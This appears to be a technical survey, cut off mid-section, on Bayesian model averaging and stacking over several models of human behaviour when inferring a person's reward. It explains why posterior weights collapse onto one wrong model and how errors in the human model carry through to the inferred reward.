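# Bayesian averaging over models of human behaviour when none of them is true

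## Inferring rewards with several models of human behaviour

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from their behaviour. Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers study versions of it, mostly for ordinary uses such as recommending films. In machine learning it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

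Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour requires an assumption about how wants turn into actions, and nobody knows the right one. A common safeguard is to infer the reward under several assumptions and average the results, weighting each assumption by its posterior probability. This is well justified if one of the assumptions is true, but it is much less clear whether it helps when all of them are false.

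A person has thirty days to pay a parking fine and lets the days pass without paying it. She may hardly care about the penalty for missing the deadline. Or she may care but be impatient, so that the nuisance of paying today outweighs anything that happens next month. A helper would leave her alone in the first case and set up an automatic payment in the second.

The dates on which people pay a fine reveal little about how impatient they are. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, compare two hypothetical people who have thirty days to pay, face a randomly varying daily cost of paying, and incur a penalty worth 5 if they never pay. One gives the future the same weight as the present. The other counts every future payoff at 0.8 of a present one, and knows she does this. Their costs also follow different distributions, with a median of about 1.6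 for her and 2.7 for the patient person. Yet on each day, their chances of paying, if they have not already paid, differ by less than 0.5%. Heidhues and Strack also prove that if the chance of finishing a task never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree of impatience some distribution of costs and benefits reproduces the behaviour exactly. This holds whether the person foresees her own impatience fully or not at all. An observer who wants to infer the costs from the dates therefore needs an assumption about impatience that comes from another source.

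### Rewards and human models

The *reward* is the function that assigns a value to each outcome according to how much the person values it, or the parameter that fixes that function. Nobody observes it directly. A *human model* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for a given reward. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes this mapping and its inverse in general terms, with a "planner" that maps parameters (wants, discount factors, mistaken beliefs) to behaviour and an "inverse planner" that maps behaviour back to parameters.

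The most common human model is *Boltzmann rationality*. It makes the probability of an action rise exponentially with the action's value:

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_r(s,a')}}$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $r$ the reward, and $Q_r(s,a)$ the value of taking action $a$ in that situation, including later consequences. The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ sets how strongly the person's choices depend on these values. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that she takes the best action approaches 1. If paying the fine today is worth 1 more than waiting, she pays with probability 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.95 at $\beta = 3$.

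The Boltzmann rule has a principled justification. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's expected reward falls short of the best possible by some fixed amount. Many probability rules fit that description. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the one with maximum entropy, which adds no further assumption, is the Boltzmann rule, with a lower $\beta$ for a larger shortfall. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, uses the rule as its likelihood. It multiplies a prior over rewards by the probability of the observed actions under each reward to get a *reward posterior*, a probability distribution over rewards given those actions.

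The first difficulty is that behaviour cannot separate the coefficient $\beta$ from the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the action probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore notes that estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward, meaning a task where the researcher already knows what the person values. The commonly used version of the model sets $\beta$ to 1.

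A worse difficulty is that Boltzmann rationality treats every mistake as noise. Between two options, it gives the better one at least an even chance. If a person picks the worse option most of the time, no value of $\beta$ can account for it, and the model can fit the behaviour only by assigning that option the higher reward. People do make mistakes of this kind. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) similarly argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain a person's behaviour even when the reward is known, then inverting it cannot recover the correct reward. That is perhaps a little strong,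 since a wrong model can infer the right reward by luck, but an observer would have no reason to expect this.

Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than rational behaviour does, if the observer has the right model of the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational traveller avoids a hole whichever of two prizes is worth more, so her route doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic traveller takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals her preference.

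### Inferring the reward and the human model together

An observer who doesn't know the right human model can use Bayes' rule to treat it as one more unknown. Evans and his co-authors worked out an early example. Each of their simulated agents has a utility function (their term for the reward), a belief about the state of the world, a noise parameter that plays the role of $\beta$, a discount constant $k$ and a type. All the agents choose by the Boltzmann rule, and an agent's type determines how it treats delay.

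One type of agent does not discount at all. The other two discount hyperbolically, multiplying a payoff at delay $d$ by $1/(1+kd)$. With $k = 1$, such an agent takes \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's \$110 counts for only \$55. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, the agent prefers the \$110, but changes its mind when day 30 arrives. A *Naive* agent plans as though its later selves will share its present valuation, while a *Sophisticated* agent foresees the change of mind.

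A small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store shows the difference. A Naive agent who values the café more highly sets off for it by the shortest path, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. A Sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer path that avoids the store. To infer all five components from an observed path, Evans and colleagues gave them independent uniform priors over bounded ranges and calculated the probability of the path for every combination on a grid.

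The paper's most telling case has three episodes, in which an agent eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and must treat the café visit as noise. The joint model gives probability 0.59 to a preference for the café, since temptation can explain the donuts. Of 50 human subjects who saw the same episodes, 54% inferred a preference for the café, and the paper counts this as agreement with the model. This is weak evidence because the 95% interval on the 54% figure is plus or minus 7 points, which includes an even split. The comparison also uses other people's guesses about the agent, not the known preferences of a real person.

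*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this construction. It sets independent priors on preference parameters and on the behavioural parameters that turn preferences into choices. The likelihood of any setting of these parameters is the product of the probabilities it gives to the actions taken. Averaging over the behavioural parameters then gives a posterior over preferences that accounts for uncertainty about behaviour.

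### Averaging over a library

The types in the donut example form a small *library*, a finite set of candidate human models. Write $M_1, \dots, M_K$ for the candidates and $D$ for the observed behaviour. The joint posterior over reward and human model is

$$p(r, M_k \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r, M_k)\, p(r \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)$$

and summing over the models gives the reward posterior:

$$p(r \mid D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(r \mid M_k, D)\; p(M_k \mid D)$$

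Statisticians call this *Bayesian model averaging*, or BMA. The factor $p(r \mid M_k, D)$ is the reward posterior within one model: what the person probably wants, if she chooses in the way $M_k$ describes. The factor $p(M_k \mid D)$ is the weight of that model in the average. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, write the weight as

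$$p(M_k \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(D \mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}, \qquad p(D \mid M_k) = \int p(D \mid r, M_k)\,p(r \mid M_k)\,dr$$

where the integral also runs over any other parameters of the model, such as $\beta$ or $k$. The quantity $p(D \mid M_k)$ is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability the model gives to the data, averaged over the model's prior on its parameters. Because it is an average and not a best fit, a model that explains the behaviour only for a narrow range of rewards pays for this. In the donut experiments, time inconsistency scored lower than false beliefs as an explanation of a single path for exactly this reason, since the path made sense only if the utilities of café and donuts lay in a narrow band.

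The weights in Bayesian model averaging also depend on how wide the priors are, even when the width barely affects the estimates. Yao and his co-authors describe a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, under a normal prior with scale 10. Widening the prior to a scale of 100 or 1000 barely changes the estimate, but it divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. So a researcher who uses a vaguer prior over rewards under one human model than under another lowers the first model's weight, perhaps without noticing.

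The attraction of averaging is that it adds doubt. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging*, a tutorial for statisticians, object to the standard practice of selecting one model and then proceeding as if it had generated the data, which they say leads to over-confident inferences and riskier decisions than people realise. How BMA repairs this is easiest to see in the variance of the averaged posterior. If model $k$ has weight $w_k$ and its reward posterior has mean $m_k$ and variance $v_k$, then

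$$\text{variance of } r = \sum_k w_k v_k + \sum_k w_k (m_k - \bar m)^2$$

where $\bar m$ is the weighted mean. The left-hand sum is the doubt that remains within each model, and the right-hand sum is the disagreement between models. A single selected model has only its own $v_k$. The disagreement term counts for something, though, only while more than one model keeps a real share of the weight.

### Three relations between the library and the truth

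Bernardo and Smith (1994) distinguished three situations a modeller may be in, and statisticians still use their names for them.

- *M-closed*: the true model is in the library, though nobody knows which one it is. For human models, the clean case is a simulation in which a researcher generates choices from a hyperbolic discounter and then averages over a library that contains that same discounter.
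- *M-complete* (some authors write "M-completed"): the true model is outside the library, but someone can write it down. A psychologist might believe in a detailed model where impatience rises with tiredness and with the hour of the day, and leave it out because the computation would take too long.
- *M-open*: the true model is outside the library and nobody can write it down. The real person with the parking fine, with her moods, half-remembered promises and dislike of official envelopes, surely belongs here.

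Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment and selection*, observe that literally M-closed situations are rare, and also give a computer simulation as the example. They add that BMA has often predicted well anyway, so acting as if the situation were M-closed is frequently "not too unreasonable". This is a fair defence of BMA for forecasting, but it applies to reward inference only if good predictions of behaviour lead to good estimates of the reward. The smoker example is a reason not to assume this.

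Outside the M-closed case, researchers disagree even about what the weights mean. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022) argues in *Model selection as point estimation* that giving probabilities to the candidates "does not make sense" in the M-complete and M-open views, because the modeller does not believe any of them. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges a perceived logical tension in doing this and regards M-open as the more realistic setting for economics, but assumes a user who is comfortable with such priors. One can still compute $p(M_k \mid D)$, but it then measures how well a candidate has fitted relative to its rivals, not anyone's probability that the candidate is true.

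Authors define M-open problems somewhat differently, as *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) points out. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023), for instance, treats them as problems with no true model at all. A milder definition, in which a true process exists but nobody can specify it, is more useful for theorems about wrong models, since those theorems need a true process to compare the models with.

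### Distance from the truth, and two ways to set the weights

The usual measure of how wrong a model is goes by the name of *KL divergence*, after Kullback and Leibler. It is the average loss in log probability from predicting with the model $q$ instead of the truth $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Suppose that on any evening a person puts off a chore with probability 0.8 and does it with probability 0.2. An "impatient" candidate predicts 0.9 and 0.1, and a "patient" candidate predicts 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence for the patient candidate is $0.8\log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$ nats per evening, where the nat is the unit for natural logarithms. For the impatient candidate it is 0.044 nats. Both candidates are wrong, but the impatient one is the *least-wrong model* because its divergence is smaller. The divergence also depends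 on the order of its arguments. If the true probability were 0.5 and the prediction 0.8, it would be 0.223 nats instead of 0.193.

BMA weights respond drastically to this divergence. If the person puts off the chore on 80 evenings out of 100 and the two candidates start with equal weight, the odds in favour of the impatient one reach about 2.8 million to one. In this example of what may be called *weight collapse*, the patient candidate drops out of the average, even though the impatient one is also false.

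*Stacking* sets the weights by another rule. Yao and his co-authors choose them to maximise the accuracy of the mixture's predictions on left-out data:

$$\hat w = \arg\max_{w}\; \sum_{i} \log\big( w_1 q_{1i} + w_2 q_{2i} + \dots + w_K q_{Ki} \big)$$

Here $q_{ki}$ is the probability that model $M_k$ gives to the $i$-th observed action after being fitted to all the other actions. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. BMA scores each model separately on the whole record, as if one of them had produced all of it. Stacking scores the combination action by action, so a model that predicts poorly overall can still get weight if it corrects the errors of a better one. On the 100 evenings, stacking gives 0.75 to the impatient model and 0.25 to the patient one, because $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, the true frequency. The mixture therefore predicts that frequency exactly,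 even though both models are false. Neither rule measures how far the inferred reward is from the real one.

### What an honest spread would be

The standard test of a posterior's confidence is *coverage*. A 90% interval for the reward should contain the true reward in 90% of cases. If such intervals contain it in only 60% of cases, the posterior is *overconfident*.

In the M-closed case, BMA passes this test on average, provided the prior is correct. If we repeatedly draw a human model from the prior over the library, a reward from that model's prior, and behaviour from the two together, then 90% of the 90% intervals computed from the behaviour will contain the reward that was drawn. Yao and colleagues call BMA optimal in this sense, referring to its performance over the joint prior distribution of the models and their parameters. The guarantee does not cover a person who matches no model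 in the library, because the draw could never have produced her.

When every candidate model is wrong, averaging over them can miss the truth even if their estimates differ widely. Heidhues and Strack consider a perfectly patient person, whose true weight on the future is 1, with five periods to complete a task and payoffs drawn from a uniform distribution. Their analyst knows the exact probability of completion in each period and the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, but wrongly assumes one of four other standard shapes for the distribution. The best-fitting estimates of the weight under these shapes are about 0.82, 0.76, 0.63 and 0.56, and the log-likelihood for the 0.82 estimate differs from that of the true model only in the fifth decimal place. Any weighted average of the four estimates, by BMA or any other rule, lies between 0.56 and 0.82, although the spread among them would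 make the average look suitably cautious.

In that example, a wrong assumption about payoffs distorts the estimate of impatience. Reward inference instead starts with assumptions about impatience and other habits of choice, and estimates what the person values. If every model in the library is wrong, does the spread of the averaged estimate still measure how wrong the inferred reward may be?

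## Theorems on model weights when every model is wrong

As the record of behaviour grows, one human model usually ends up with nearly all the weight, whether or not the library contains the true model.

### How fast the losing model disappears

Take two human models that make fixed predictions, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and a person whose choices are independent draws from a true distribution $p$. After she has made the choices $a_1, \dots, a_n$, Bayes' rule gives

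$$\log \frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_2 \mid D)} = \log \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{q_1(a_i)}{q_2(a_i)}$$

Each choice adds one term to the sum. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value, which is the difference between the two models' KL divergences:

$$\sum_a p(a) \log \frac{q_1(a)}{q_2(a)} = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_2) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_1) = \Delta$$

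The sum is therefore about $n\Delta$, and with equal priors the odds in favour of the first model are about $e^{n\Delta}$. If the first model is closer to the truth by 0.01 nats per choice, the odds reach about 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 choices and 485 million to 1 after 2,000. A gap of 0.01 nats is small, about the difference between a model that predicts 80% and one that predicts 74% for a person who puts off a chore on 80% of evenings.

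Real human models have free parameters, such as the reward and the rationality coefficient. Then $\Delta$ compares the best-fitting version of each model, and the marginal likelihood brings in a penalty for the parameters. For a smooth model with $d$ of them, a standard approximation is

$$\log p(D \mid M) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat\theta, M) - \tfrac{d}{2} \log n + \text{constant}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best fit to the data. The penalty grows much more slowly than $n\Delta$. One extra parameter costs a model about 3.5 in log odds at 1,000 choices. The width of the prior enters through the constant: making the prior on one parameter ten times wider costs 2.3, which 230 choices make up if the gap is 0.01 nats. Priors can delay the collapse but they can't prevent it.

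The collapse is much slower when one model contains the other as a special case and the extra parameter brings it no closer to the truth. This happens, for example, when Boltzmann models with and without a discount constant are applied to a person who ignores delay. Here $\Delta$ is zero and only the penalty separates the models. Rossell (2018), in *Concentration of posterior model probabilities and normalized L0 criteria*, contrasts the two rates. The odds fall as a power of $n$ for a needlessly large model, but exponentially for a model that lacks something the best one has. With one spare parameter, ten times as much data cuts the larger model's odds only by a factor of about three. This does little harm, since the larger model ends up with nearly the same estimate of the reward.

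### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966) gave the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. He dropped the assumption that the true distribution belongs to the model and showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior still concentrates on a limited set of parameter values, which he called the asymptotic carrier. These are the values, among those the prior allows, at which the KL divergence from the true distribution is smallest.

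Berk's theorem applies to a library of human models if one treats the human model and the reward as a single parameter. Bayesian model averaging is then ordinary Bayesian inference in one large model, and its posterior concentrates on whichever pair of human model and reward comes closest to the person's behaviour.

*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives a modern set of sufficient conditions. The observations are independent draws from one distribution, a single member of the model has the smallest divergence, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the prior gives positive probability to the members whose divergence is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum. Under these conditions, the posterior probability goes to zero for any convex set of distributions (one that contains all mixtures of its members) whose divergences all exceed the minimum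 by some fixed margin. But the distributions far from the best one do not usually form a convex set, and the paper has examples in which the condition on the prior is not enough for the posterior to concentrate. One simple way to get concentration is to require a compact parameter space, where closeness in divergence also implies closeness in the parameter, as *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response* (2014) does.

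These extra conditions matter little for a finite library with fixed predictions, where the law of large numbers is sufficient. Richer models can behave less well. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, reports simulations in which the posterior concentrated on a mixture of members instead of the single best one. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that exponential families behave well under mild assumptions. For a repeated one-step choice, the Boltzmann rule is an exponential family if each option's value is linear in the unknown parameters.

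Independent draws from one distribution poorly describe a person who faces different choices every day. If the situations arrive at random, an observer can treat each situation and the action taken in it as one observation, and the divergence becomes an average over situations. Which model is least wrong then depends on the mix of situations. A model of a hyperbolic discounter might predict choices between today and tomorrow better than a model of a patient person, but predict choices about next year less well. Ramamoorthi and his co-authors also extend their theorems to observations that are independent but differ in distribution, though they call this part preliminary.

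Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, avoid assumptions about the true process by measuring divergence from the frequencies in the data. Their main theorem covers a finite set of possible outcomes and a prior that gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of every distribution it allows. Consider all the distributions whose divergence from the observed frequencies exceeds the minimum by more than $\varepsilon$. Their total posterior probability after $n$ observations is at most

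$$\frac{1}{A}\, e^{-\alpha \varepsilon n}$$

for any $\alpha$ below 1, where $A$ depends on the prior, $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ but not on the data. The bound holds for every sequence of observations the prior does not rule out, including those of a person whose habits drift. Fudenberg and his co-authors use it to derive a rate for Berk's theorem.

A posterior that concentrates on a set of models may still not converge within that set. Berk gave an example in which it never converges, and Fudenberg and his co-authors gave a very simple one. Two models give a "yes" probability 1/4 and 3/4, and the observations alternate between yes and no, starting with yes. The odds between the models are 1 to 1 after every even number of observations and 3 to 1 after every odd number, so they never converge.

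### Why the odds cannot show that a model is right

The KL divergence of a model $q$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log p(a) - \sum_a p(a) \log q(a)$$

The left-hand sum does not involve the model, so it cancels in the difference between two models' divergences. Any error that all the candidates share cancels too. Two models with divergences of 0.001 and 0.011 nats produce the same expected log odds as two models with divergences of 0.501 and 0.511. A posterior probability of 0.9999 for hyperbolic discounting therefore means only that it did better than the other candidates, and all of them, including hyperbolic discounting, may predict behaviour very badly.

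Suppose two people each put off a chore on 80 evenings out of 100. One decides at random every evening, and the other does the chore every fifth evening. For both people, the data favour a model that predicts postponement with probability 0.9 over one that predicts it with probability 0.5 by 2.8 million to one, because the odds depend only on how many evenings each person postponed. Neither model represents the second person's regular habit.

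A model's own score would not reveal this error any more than the odds do. A model that predicts 0.8 every evening loses 0.50 nats per evening on both records. That loss is unavoidable for the first person, whose randomness the model describes exactly, but all of it is error for the second. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need to know how random the person really is or try a model that looks for patterns across evenings.

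### When the models are equally wrong

If $\Delta$ is zero because two different models are equally far from the truth, the models do not share the weight, as Yang and Zhu (2018) show in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. Their simplest case is a fair coin and two models of it, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and the other with 0.6. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, with equal steps up and down and nothing to pull them back to zero.

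A surplus of 12 heads is enough to give the second model a posterior probability above 0.99. In 1,000 tosses, the surplus of heads or tails is typically around 32, which corresponds to odds of over 400,000 to 1. Yang and Zhu calculate that both models keep a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, 9% with 10,000, and 0.9% with a million. In nearly all large datasets, one model therefore has a probability above 0.99, and chance determines which one, so two long records of the same person's choices could lead to confident and opposite conclusions.

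Exact ties must be rare, but near ties cause similar trouble. In Yang and Zhu's words, the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable". They change the first model's chance of heads to 0.42, which makes it less wrong than the model with 0.6. The gap is about 0.0074 nats per toss, so after 1,000 tosses the log odds should favour the 0.42 model by 7.4 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11.5. In 14.8% of datasets of this size, the more wrong model has a posterior probability above 0.99. The chance of such a result is above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

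The danger depends on both the gap and how differently the two models predict single observations. If the candidates are 0.4 and 0.42, both wrong in the same direction, the gap is still 0.0074 nats, but the models nearly agree about every toss. The standard deviation after 1,000 tosses is then only 1.3, so the less wrong model wins almost every time. A confident result by luck is therefore most likely when the models err in opposite directions, such as when one overstates impatience and the other ignores it.

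Yang and Zhu sort the behaviour of equally right or equally wrong models in large datasets into three classes:

| Class | Relation between the two models | Posterior probability of one of them |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | Identical, or overlapping around the best fit | Settles on one value between 0 and 1 |
| "Bad" | Different, but with the same predictions at their best-fitting parameter values | Varies from dataset to dataset across the whole range |
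| "Ugly" | Equally wrong, with different predictions even at the best fit | Near 0 in some datasets and near 1 in the others |

Yang and Zhu's example of the "bad" class is a balance with no bias. One model assumes the balance has an unknown negative bias and the other assumes an unknown positive bias, so the best-fitting bias is zero under both. If the models assume the correct measurement error, the posterior probability of a negative bias is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they overstate the balance's precision, probabilities near 0 or 1 become more common. Yang and Zhu's formula implies that if the models assume a standard deviation one third of the true one, about 58% of large datasets give more than 95% posterior probability to one direction of bias.

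The "ugly" behaviour can occur even when the models have free parameters. Yang and Zhu draw data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare a model that fixes the variance at 4 with one that fixes it at about 0.39. Both leave the mean free, and they are equally wrong. The weight again goes almost entirely to one model or the other. This barely affects the estimate of the mean, because both models centre it correctly. But if models of human behaviour give different reward estimates for the same choices, the averaged estimate depends on which model gets the weight.

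#### The evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain a puzzle in phylogenetics, the study of how species are related. Phylogenetic analysis is structured much like reward inference. The biologist wants to infer the tree of descent from DNA sequences, and to do so needs a model of how DNA changes along the tree's branches. That model may well be wrong.

The first Bayesian analysis of this kind used 739 sites from 11 genes in five species of great apes. It gave a sensible tree, but with a posterior probability of 0.9999, which Yang and Zhu call uncomfortably high. Most estimates of the probability of a group of species are now 100%, so biologists often report only those that are lower. Yet different models of DNA change can favour conflicting trees for the same data, and so can analysing proteins instead of the DNA that encodes them.

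Researchers have also simulated sequences from a "star tree", in which three species split from a common ancestor at the same time, and then compared the three trees in which one species splits off first. The data support no tree over the others, so most biologists would like each to receive a probability of one third. Instead, the probabilities vary from dataset to dataset, and sometimes one tree gets strong support. When the model of DNA change is correct, this is the "bad" behaviour, because each of the three trees matches the star tree when its extra branch has length zero. Yang and Zhu suggest that the "ugly" behaviour may be a major cause of the spuriously high probabilities in real analyses, though they do not claim to have shown this for any particular tree.

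### Behaviourally equivalent models keep their share

Two pairs of human model and reward are *behaviourally equivalent* if they give the same action probabilities in every situation observed. This is the "good" class. More data from those situations cannot change the odds between the pairs, so averaging preserves the uncertainty between them, but their relative weights come from the prior.

Two Boltzmann models with different rationality coefficients are an example. Suppose a person picks the first of two options 73% of the time. Under a model with $\beta = 1$, this option is worth 1 more to her than the other, and under a model with $\beta = 2$, it is worth 0.5 more. Both models fit her choices perfectly. If the observer gives the models equal prior probability, and gives the difference in value the same normal prior with standard deviation 10 under each, the weights approach 2/3 and 1/3.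 The first model gets more weight because the prior covers a range of behaviour twice as wide under the second, and so puts half as much probability near 73%. The averaged difference in value is then 0.83. If the observer instead halves the prior's standard deviation under the second model, the weights stay at 1/2 and the average is 0.75. Observing more choices between these two options would not change either average.

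Yang and Zhu give a similar example with a fair coin. One model allows any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6, and the other allows any chance from 0 to 1. With uniform priors, the narrower model's probability approaches 5/6 because its prior is five times as dense around one half.

Nearly equivalent models also keep their weight for a long time. With a gap of 0.00001 nats, about as small as the one in Heidhues and Strack's deadline example, it takes about a million observations to reach odds of 22,000 to 1. Weight collapse is therefore fast between models that predict visibly different behaviour, but slow or absent between models that differ mainly in the inferred reward, which are the ones an observer needs to tell apart to learn the reward.

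### The limit within a single model

Once one human model has nearly all the weight, the averaged reward posterior is nearly the same as the posterior within that model. If that model is wrong, more data concentrates the posterior around the *pseudo-true reward*, the reward at which the model comes closest to the true behaviour. More data does not reduce the difference between the pseudo-true reward and the true reward.

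For a correct model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes the final approach. With enough data the posterior is close to a normal distribution, and its 95% intervals contain the true parameter in about 95% of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove a version for wrong models. It requires a log-likelihood that varies smoothly with the parameter, a divergence with a single, properly curved minimum at $\theta^*$, and a prior density that is continuous and positive there. The posterior must also already be shrinking towards $\theta^*$ at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, for which they give separate conditions. Then

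$$\text{posterior} \approx N\!\left(\hat\theta,\; \tfrac{1}{n} V^{-1}\right), \qquad \hat\theta \approx N\!\left(\theta^*,\; \tfrac{1}{n} V^{-1} J V^{-1}\right)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence at $\theta^*$, and $J$ is the variance, under the true distribution, of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. The left-hand formula gives the posterior uncertainty, and the right-hand formula gives the estimate's actual variation from sample to sample. Statisticians call $V^{-1} J V^{-1}$ the *sandwich covariance* because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$.

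In a correct model $J$ equals $V$, and the two variances agree. In a wrong model they usually differ, so the intervals have the wrong width even for the pseudo-true parameter. Both variances shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so more data does not remove the mismatch. Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that fixes the variance of a normal distribution at 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, the 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 67% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, the interval is too wide and almost always contains the true mean.

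The same thing happens to an inferred reward if choices come in runs. Suppose a person decides each Monday whether to do a nightly chore that week, and puts it off in 80% of weeks. If a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ treats each evening as a fresh decision, the estimated reward for putting off the chore is about 1.39 higher than for doing it. After 364 evenings, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.13. But she has made only 52 decisions, so the estimate's real standard deviation is about 0.35, and the 95% intervals contain the pseudo-true value of 1.39 only about 54% of the time.

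A library does not fix this if all its models treat the evenings as independent. Summing the log-likelihood ratios also counts each decision seven times, so the odds between the models become too extreme. Rossell finds a related problem in Gaussian regression, where ignoring correlation between errors can increase the number of false positives.

### The limit of stacking weights

Stacking generally ends not on one model but on the mixture of predictions with the smallest divergence from the truth. The limit theorem behind this concerns the score on left-out data. For any fixed set of weights $w$, as the number of observations grows,

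$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p(a_i \mid D_{-i}, M_k) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_{k} w_k\, p(\tilde a \mid D, M_k)\Big] \;\to\; 0$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the record without the $i$-th action and $\tilde a$ is a new action from the same person. The average score on left-out actions thus approaches the expected score on new ones. Because the score is a concave function of the weights, the weights that maximise the one also approach those that maximise the other, if these are unique.

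Yao and colleagues credit Le and Clarke (2017) with the proof, which covers squared error and the logarithmic score under mild conditions. Clyde and Iversen (2013) had treated stacking as a decision problem when the true model is not on the list. The modeller chooses the weights that maximise the mixture's expected usefulness, and need not assign any candidate a probability of being true.

Yang and Zhu's fair-coin example shows how different the limits of BMA and stacking can be. When the two candidate models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6, BMA ends up with almost all its weight on one or the other. Stacking approaches equal weights, and its mixture predicts the coin exactly. With 0.42 and 0.6, BMA eventually settles on 0.42, while stacking gives it a weight of 0.56 and again predicts one half. With 0.4 and 0.42, no mixture can reach one half, so stacking puts all its weight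 on 0.42, as BMA does. Stacking improves on the best single model only if the candidates' errors can offset one another.

Stacking also fails when two models are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they give the same predictions. Every division of weight between them then has the same score, so the weights have no unique limit. In the example with $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the averaged difference in value could be anything from 0.5 to 1, depending on how the software breaks the tie.

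BMA and stacking also leave different reward posteriors once the posterior within each model has narrowed. BMA usually leaves one spike, at the pseudo-true reward of the model that ends up with nearly all the weight. Stacking leaves a spike at the pseudo-true reward of each model with positive weight. The limit theorem is about predicting actions, so it gives no reason to expect the true reward at any of the spikes or between them, even though stacking's posterior may look more cautious.

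## Theorems on how errors in the human model reach the reward

As the record of behaviour grows, the reward inferred under a wrong human model converges to that model's pseudo-true reward, which may differ from the true one. Weight collapse leaves the model closest to the person's behaviour, so it would do little harm if a nearly right model always gave a nearly right reward. Some theorems bound the error in the reward by the error in behaviour, but others show that a tiny error in the human model can leave the reward badly wrong. The two groups differ mainly in which rewards they allow and how they measure the distance between rewards.

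### A small difference in behaviour, a large error in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result of each kind. They describe the reward by a parameter $\theta$, and estimate $\theta$ by maximum likelihood under an assumed human model $\tilde\pi$. The true value is $\theta^*$, the estimate is $\tilde\theta$, and the person's actual way of choosing is $\pi^*$.

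Their negative result, Theorem 2, starts from any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any $\varepsilon > 0$. There is then a possible person whose behaviour is within $\varepsilon$ of the model in KL divergence, in every situation and for every reward. The actions in the dataset are the most likely ones for this person, and yet

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 > \tfrac{1}{2} \sup_{\theta, \theta'} \|\theta - \theta'\|^2$$

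The constant of one half is too high. If $\theta$ ranges from 0 to 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25, a quarter of the largest squared distance. In general, the construction can guarantee only a quarter, which is still a very large error.

The construction picks a $\theta^*$ far from the estimate and changes the model's predictions for that reward alone. It places a tall, narrow spike of probability density around each action in the dataset, which makes the observed actions the most likely for someone with reward $\theta^*$. The spikes are so narrow that they contain almost no probability, so the KL divergence stays small. The observer's model has no spikes, so the observer still infers $\tilde\theta$.

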